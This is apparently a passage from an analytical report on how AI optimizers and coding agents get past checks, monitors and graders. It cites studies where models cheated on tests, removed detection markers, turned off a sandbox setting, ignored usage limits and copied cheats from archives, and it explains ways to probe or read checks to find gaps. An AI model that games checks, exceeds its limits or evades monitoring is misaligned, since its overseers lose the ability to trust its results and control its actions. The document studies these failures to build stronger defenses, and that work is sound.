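The false alarms in Hinted MMLU are less serious than they look. Most of those prompts did contain an instruction to exploit the hint, but the smaller model didn't reliably follow it.

Biddulph and Carroll compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, and had the monitor read the trained model's reasoning instead. Among Word Chain models that exploited the grader in more than 60 percent of responses, the monitor's recall was 93 percent when it read prompts and 1 percent when it read reasoning. But the researchers had told the optimizers that produced these prompts to look for exploits. Only one Word Chain run without that instruction exploited the grader that often, and recall on its prompts was 32 percent. That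 is still far better than 1 percent, but a team that relied on the monitor would miss most of the exploitation.

Some prompts encouraged exploitation without describing it. One included an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. In an earlier version of Word Chain, a prompt required a chain of exactly three words and banned weak links. The model usually responded by using a weak link without mentioning that it was weak. A shop could create the same kind of conflict by requiring its pipeline to satisfy every customer and never approve an undeserved refund.

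A readable exploit is also easier to remove. When another model deleted the offending instructions, the exploitation rate fell (from 47 to 25 percent in Word Chain) and the score on the real goal rose. The owners of the support pipeline could likewise delete a line such as "approve any refund the customer asks for", though they would have less success if the optimizer had moved the policy into a numerical threshold in the code.

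### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

In the main Word Chain cleanup, the researchers told the reviewing model which exploit to remove. When they gave it only a general definition of reward hacking, the exploitation rate fell only from 47 to 43 percent. The model left in the instruction "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't been told that every user asks for a critique. The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two settings, where the exploit looks wrong even without that context.

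The shop's reviewer would have the same problem. If the owners give it customer satisfaction as the goal, it may rate the generous candidate as excellent. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily do better, because it would judge the candidate against the same wrong goal. The reviewer needs the information that the score leaves out, such as who deserves a refund and how much the shop expects to pay.

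Two models can also miss the same thing because they learned similar habits in training. Suppose the optimizer fails to recognize 20 percent of bad candidates as bad, and the reviewer has the same failure rate. If *m* is this rate and *ρ* the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*).

If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent of problems get past both the optimizer and the reviewer. This rises to 12 percent if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and if they always make the same mistakes, the reviewer catches nothing that the optimizer missed. In the self-review experiment, the same model filled both roles, which may help explain the poor results.

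Changing the reviewer reveals different mistakes. Biddulph and Carroll first used GPT-5 as their monitor, then repeated the monitoring on 500 prompts with Claude Opus 5. The two models disagreed on 4.2 percent of prompts overall but on 23.8 percent in Word Chain, where only Claude found an exploit in 14 of the 15 disagreements. A different reviewer isn't always right, though. One of the researchers checked eight disagreements about prompts and reasoning, and agreed with Claude on five and with GPT-5 on three.

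Two human annotators also caught exploits that a model missed. Each found that 11 of 15 Targeted Sycophancy prompts stated an exploit, while the model found only 8. The three it missed told the assistant to agree with certain kinds of belief, such as fears of surveillance, instead of with everyone. The equivalent for the shop would be a prompt to approve every refund for late parcels but handle other requests properly. A reviewer looking for a policy of refunding everyone might miss it.

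Owners can measure these gaps before they rely on a reviewer. They can write some bad candidates, including subtle ones, mix them with ordinary candidates and count how many of the bad ones the reviewer catches. They should also have a person read a sample of the candidates the reviewer approves, because the owners' examples will contain only the faults they have already thought of.

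## Whether the checks hold against an optimizer that reasons about them

A capable optimizer may find faults that the owners haven't thought of. It may also work out how the schema, the analyzer and the evaluator function, then design a candidate to get past them.

The pessimistic view is that it will succeed sooner or later. The argument has five premises:

1. The optimizer can learn how a check works from its code, its documentation or the candidates it rejects.
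2. Some forbidden designs pass the check.
3. Some of these designs score higher than the permitted ones.
4. The search finds such a design and keeps it.
5. No other layer of protection stops it.

Together, the premises imply that the shop will end up running a forbidden pipeline. In the case of the ban on memory, the optimizer learns that the analyzer looks for steps that save notes. The analyzer misses a REF line at the end of a reply, and remembering earlier complaints makes customers happier, so a candidate that uses the line scores well and the search keeps it. If the sandbox resets the order records after every test, the tests never expose the memory.

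The owners can block this conclusion by making any of the last four premises false. Making the first false is not enough, because a search can also find a gap by luck. Knowing how the check works only makes the search faster, though sometimes far faster.

### What an optimizer can find out

An optimizer can find out about the checks without being told. In Thaman's benchmark, the system prompt didn't mention evaluation, but models still came across exploitable parts of the setup, such as a parser or a benchmark script, while exploring files as part of their normal work on a task.

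Moving the checks to the trusted side hides those files, but the optimizer still sees which candidates fail. Suppose the gate rejects a candidate with 16 edits, one of which breaks a rule. The optimizer can submit half of the edits, see whether the gate rejects them, and keep halving whichever group contains the bad edit. Four submissions are enough to identify it, even if the gate reports only pass or fail.

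Hiding the checks can still help a lot. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on the ordinary versions and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still read the expected answers and write code that returned them.

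Newer evidence is also fairly encouraging. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents couldn't see how the grader would score them, and the grader used its own clean copy of the code. The researchers checked every run and found few attempts to exploit the grading, with a highest rate of 5.3 percent for any model. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight exploits of other kinds earned some reward, but not enough to change any model's rank.

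An older case shows how hiding a check can fail. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding pipeline that rewrites its own code and archives the resulting versions. In one experiment, the goal was to stop the underlying model from inventing tool calls, which it sometimes wrote out as plain text with made-up results. The pipeline recorded a marker whenever a real tool ran. A hidden scoring function looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they meant the model was imitating a tool.

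One version got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the scoring function could no longer detect the invented calls. Another version reduced the problem without removing them and scored 1.67. The optimizer never saw the scoring function, but it could edit the code containing the markers that the function depended on. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no figures.

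### Checks without gaps

An optimizer that understands a check can exploit it only if the check has gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compared faulty and strict versions of the programs that grade a model's answers during training. A simple search tried answers from a fixed pool, using only the grader's verdicts as feedback. In 100 trials on math problems and 100 on structured tool calls, it always found an exploit in the faulty graders within four tries. It never found one in the strict graders, however many tries it had. The strict graders may still have had gaps that no answer in the pool could reveal, but the result shows that exploiting an obvious gap takes little skill.

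A sound check, such as SEVerA's guard, catches every violation of the property it tests, so it works even if the optimizer can read it. The shop's owners can enforce three of their prohibitions this way, using permitted lists and a proxy to block new tools, unapproved models and extra model calls.

The other two prohibitions are harder to enforce. As the data-flow rule showed, a sound check against memory would also reject the original pipeline. No sound check can tell whether a reply will sway a model that grades replies. An optimizer blocked by the sound checks will therefore have more success breaking the rules that lack one. The owners could instead remove the opportunity to break these rules, for instance by storing replies where the pipeline can't read them.

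### Why forbidden designs often score higher

The third premise is plausible for the support pipeline. Its owners banned extra models, extra calls and lasting memory because these cost money or create risks, but all three could well improve the replies.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early pipeline optimizer in which GPT-4 rewrote the program that called it. The program had limits on its use of the model and the evaluator. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce these limits, most versions obeyed them at first, but versions that ignored them performed better, so the search favored those. Some rewrites also removed the limits from the code for the sake of "simplification".

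The incentive to use a forbidden design is weaker when a permitted one does just as well. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small coding models that learned to cheat on tests, then had them work with ordinary models. In one experiment, another model combined a cheating program with three programs from ordinary models. When at least one of those three had also passed the tests, the final program almost never contained the cheat. When none had, the cheat sometimes survived, most often when Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the combining.

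Owners can therefore reduce cheating by setting goals that honest designs can reach, and by letting the optimizer report when no honest design can reach a goal. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These models are more than a year old, but the option takes little effort to add, and the support pipeline's optimizer may need it, because owners who ask for 100 percent satisfied customers and no undeserved refunds have unintentionally set an impossible task.

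### Many tries at an imperfect check

Suppose a check misses a share *e* of forbidden candidates. If an optimizer makes *n* independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

APSIS missed 16 percent of the faulty pipelines in its benchmark. With *e* = 0.16 and 20 tries, the chance is 97 percent.

| Share the check misses | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
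| 16% | 16% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Only forbidden candidates count as tries. If one candidate in ten breaks a rule, the optimizer needs about 200 candidates to make 20 tries.

The same formula applies to rare behavior by the optimizer. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 separate improvements to the same program, which contained a setting that kept code inside a sandbox. Of these, 0.42 percent turned the setting off or otherwise ran code outside the sandbox. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 0.12 percent. Adding a warning didn't lower either rate. The accompanying comments gave reasons such as efficiency, and a simple text search found the violations. These rates are historical and are weak evidence about current models, but a rare event becomes likely in a long search. At 0.42 percent per attempt, 165 attempts give an even chance of at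 least one violation.

Those 10,000 attempts were independent because each started from the same program. Attempts to pass a check usually aren't independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low.

Repeated tries are less dangerous when they resemble one another. A deterministic check returns the same result for the same candidate every time, so resubmitting a rejected candidate achieves nothing. Small variations may not help either. If APSIS reliably catches loops with no exit, it will probably reject all 20 versions of such a loop that an optimizer writes.

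APSIS's 16 percent miss rate comes from accidental bugs. An optimizer that knows which bugs APSIS looks for can avoid them, so the miss rate against such an optimizer may be far higher.

### Three optimizers and the same checks

Imagine a collection of forbidden designs, a few of which pass the check. One optimizer picks designs at random and may repeat itself. A second sees only scores and verdicts, and never repeats a rejected design. A third reads the check's code and understands it well enough to identify a design that passes. The average number of tries each needs is:

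| Optimizer | 4 of 25 designs pass | 1 of 1,000 designs passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 6.3 | 1,000 |
| Sees only scores and verdicts | 5.2 | 500.5 |
| Reads the check | 1 | 1 |

Reading the check helps an optimizer most when gaps are rare. Fixing the common gaps therefore protects well against a random search but may give almost no protection against an optimizer that reads the check. A real model that sees only scores would probably do better than the table suggests, since it can infer from one rejection that similar designs will fail too.

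de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, provide an analogy from mathematics. Their optimizers designed numerical methods, and one fixed verifier judged them all. It accepted 13.3 percent of random designs, 26.7 percent from language models shown only the structure of earlier designs, and 55.0 percent from models that also saw detailed measurements. The accepted designs were legitimate, so nobody was evading anything. The result suggests that feedback helps a model satisfy a verifier's conditions, but the researchers warn that the comparison isn't fully causal, and the middle group's advantage over random search could be chance.

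Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, more directly measured the effect of reading a check. They started with 102 command-line tasks and had a weaker model find and repair faults in the checks for up to 15 rounds. They then told stronger models, the attackers, to get full marks without doing the task. Some attackers received the checks' source code and the list of files the checks would examine, and others received neither. Each model had three attempts per task.

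| Attacker | Could read the checks | Success per attempt (%) | Success within three attempts (%) | Prediction if attempts were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 7.8 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 49.3 | 61.8 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 12.1 | 17.6 | 32.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 63.1 | 71.6 | 95.0 |

Reading the checks made an attempt five to six times as likely to succeed. The values in the last column, which come from applying the formula to the success rate per attempt, are too high in every row. Some tasks had checks with an easy gap and others didn't, so a model that failed once on a task was likely to fail again.

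The attackers followed instructions to cheat, so the experiment measures whether models can cheat, not whether they would choose to. It also used ordinary programming tasks. None of these studies tested the first premise directly, which would require giving one pipeline optimizer the usual instruction to raise the score and varying only whether it could read the checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the most similar setting, but no published figures.

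### Models that decline to cheat

The fourth premise also depends on whether the optimizer is willing to use a gap. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 programming problems with a faulty test and showed it a teammate's cheat that had passed. In all 84 cases, the model reported the faulty test and didn't cheat. Instructions can also affect whether a model cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of one set of tasks with the loosest prompt and 1 percent with the strictest. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33 percent.

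Other results are less reassuring. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), agents could see a public score as they worked, and they exploited it in 403 of 1,326 runs. Twelve of the 13 agents did so at least once, and the more capable agents tended to do it more. Cheating can also depend on the setting. When Hu and colleagues showed programs containing cheats to GPT-5.5, it almost never copied the cheats in its first submission. But after a first submission failed and it saw the error report, it cheated in up to 29.5 percent of cases. Optimizers regularly face similar conditions, because their loop consists largely of failed attempts followed by feedback.

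A model that never intends to cheat can still produce a pipeline that breaks the design limits, because the search keeps changes that raise the score, whatever the model intended. For example, the model might add a REF line to help staff find old conversations. If the line also gives the pipeline a memory, and the memory raises the score, the search will keep it.

### When layers of protection multiply

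Owners often hope that a second layer will catch what the first one missed. Suppose three layers each miss 16 percent of forbidden candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.4 percent.

That is a great improvement, though 100 independent tries would still give an optimizer a 34 percent chance of success. The protection is much weaker if the layers share blind spots. The combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate *on the candidates the first one missed*, and so on. If the second and third layers each miss half of the candidates that reach them, 4 percent get past all three, and 20 tries give the optimizer a 56 percent chance of success.

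Layers can share mistakes because two models, such as an optimizer and its reviewer, may have learned the same habits, or because one layer's verdict may influence the next. Hu and colleagues asked models to review code before its release, and the models caught most of the cheats. When they also showed the models that the code had passed its tests, most of the models let more cheats through. The models should have treated the pass as weak evidence, since every successful cheat passes the tests.

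The search itself can make the layers' mistakes coincide. If the optimizer learns only whether a candidate passed every layer, it will keep searching until one does, and that candidate's flaws will be ones they all miss. The owners can prevent this by keeping one layer out of the search and using it to review only the winning candidate. The optimizer then gets one try at that layer instead of 100, as long as the search doesn't resume after a rejection.

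Layers that work in different ways are also less likely to fail together. The cap in the payment service doesn't read the candidate's code or its replies, so wording that misleads a reviewer has no effect on it.

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A short key is easier to keep secret and to change than the design of the cipher.

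For the support pipeline, the design is the code of the checks. The held-out requests, or the random numbers that generate them, are the closest thing to a key, and the owners can replace them after every search. In *OWE-Bench*, private random seeds served as a key for some of the test data. The model Sol tried to guess them by testing many candidates, and failed.

Many checks have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can be replaced if it leaks. Once an optimizer knows the patterns that a static analyzer looks for, the owners have to write new patterns to restore secrecy. Secrecy does protect such checks, as the success rates of 7.8 and 49.3 percent show, but it is hard to know how long it will last, because the optimizer can learn from rejections and a published check may end up in a later model's training data.

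Keeping the checks secret can also hide their weaknesses from their owners. Zeng and colleagues repeated their experiment on 53 KernelBench tasks. Without the source code of the strengthened checks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 failed every time they tried to cheat them. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 62.9 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 81.1 percent. An owner who had tested the checks only against models that couldn't read them might have thought them secure.

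The same study shows why the owners' testers should see everything. On the command-line tasks, a weaker model looked for faults in the checks and could normally read their source. When the researchers hid the source from it, it found fewer faults, and the repaired checks were worse. Claude Opus 5, which could read the checks, got past them in 91.2 percent of attempts, compared with 63.1 percent when the weaker model had seen the source. Even with full access, later repairs helped less. The first two rounds lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 96.1 to 76.8 percent, and it took 13 more rounds to lower it to 63.1 percent.

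Hiding information from the optimizer also makes its legitimate work harder. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the evaluator's source code with an English description, GPT-4 produced useful improvements less often. The shop's owners could reasonably tell the optimizer the rules but keep the checks' code private, while giving their testers both. They should accept a check only if testers with this information can't get around it, and treat the secrecy as an extra margin of safety.

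### Past candidates as a source of cheats

Most optimizers read an archive of earlier candidates, so an optimizer that can't get past a check on its own may find a working example there. Vaid's November 2026 study shows how strongly such examples can influence a model. It had 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

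Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of one another's code from the previous round. Software labeled each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat that the record listed as accepted. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68 percent. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, and some said so in their reasoning. But they could also see from the record that the cheat worked, which may explain why so many still copied it after the reversal.

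Catching cheats also didn't stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 new agents then each saw one of these cheats in the record with the reviewer's label, which was almost always "rejected", and 59 of them cheated. For a pipeline optimizer, this means that correctly rejected code can still do harm if it stays in the archive.

Unlike Vaid's shared record, an archive usually holds the optimizer's own earlier work, but this makes only a small difference. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. The bigger difference is that honest code could never pass Vaid's faulty test, whereas a pipeline optimizer can usually make some honest progress. The 94 percent figure is therefore more relevant to a search that has stopped improving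 than to one that has just begun.

Hu and colleagues give a formula for when cheats spread through shared code. Suppose a model reads *k* passing programs before it writes its own. Let *θ* be the chance that it produces a successful cheat when exactly one of the *k* contains one, and *u* its success rate when none do. While cheats are still rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing programs by

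*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

If an optimizer reads five earlier candidates, copies a cheat 10 percent of the time when only one of them contains it, and succeeds honestly 60 percent of the time, *R* is 0.83 and cheats die out. If the honest success rate falls to 30 percent, *R* rises to 1.67 and cheats spread. The formula assumes that the model reads a random sample of programs. Many archives sample high scorers more often, and the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which versions to build on partly by score, so a successful cheat would spread faster in these systems.

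In some chains of models that learned from one another, code comments justifying a cheat became more frequent and more persuasive over time, even after the model that introduced the cheat was no longer in the chain. Archives that store an optimizer's explanations could have the same problem.

Vaid recommends that the archive's owners accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which keeps many cheats from being labeled as accepted. Warnings also helped, but mainly before acceptance. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabeled, and 82 percent if the record showed it as accepted. The owners could also delete the code of forbidden candidates and keep only a note of the rule they broke, though whether removal works still needs testing, as Vaid suggests. In one experiment, new agents worked on a new problem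 with only an earlier agent's notes. They cheated 39 percent of the time if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent otherwise, so notes seem to pass on much less cheating than code does.

Optimizers learn from failed candidates, so deleting them loses useful information. The owners can limit this loss by deleting only candidates that broke a rule and keeping those that merely scored badly. When they discover a cheat late, they also need to delete its descendants, which may contain the same trick in a different form.

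### Selection, exploitation and long-term strategy

A forbidden design can get past the checks through blind selection, deliberate exploitation or long-term strategy. These routes require different amounts of reasoning from the optimizer, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Blind selection requires no understanding of the checks. The optimizer varies its designs, some variations happen to break a rule and score well, and the search keeps them. STOP's programs that ignored their limits are a clear example. So are the edits that are harmful only in combination, since the optimizers that wrote them weren't trying to cause harm.

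There is also strong evidence of deliberate exploitation, in which a model recognizes a gap and writes a candidate to use it. Models in *ImpossibleBench* and Vaid's experiments wrote code to pass tests that contradicted their instructions, and some optimized prompts describe the exploit explicitly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers are harder to classify. The model removed them against instructions, but it may have been tidying the code, and the search would have rewarded the change either way.

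An optimizer with a strategy spanning many rounds might propose one edit to prepare for another a week later, or leave a useful fragment in the archive for a future version of itself. None of these experiments shows an optimizer doing this. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. This pattern looks more like imitation than a lasting plan. However, the experiments weren't designed to detect such strategies, and most gave the models little opportunity to pursue one.

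Optimizers are gaining more opportunity to carry out long-term plans. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the optimizer can rewrite its own method of making improvements. The optimizer has access to the entire archive and the number of rounds remaining. During the experiments it developed a persistent memory and a way to track performance across rounds, apparently because they helped it improve its designs. An optimizer would need similar tools to carry out a long-term plan. In this system, as in most current ones, any such plan would have to be stored between rounds in files that the owners can read.
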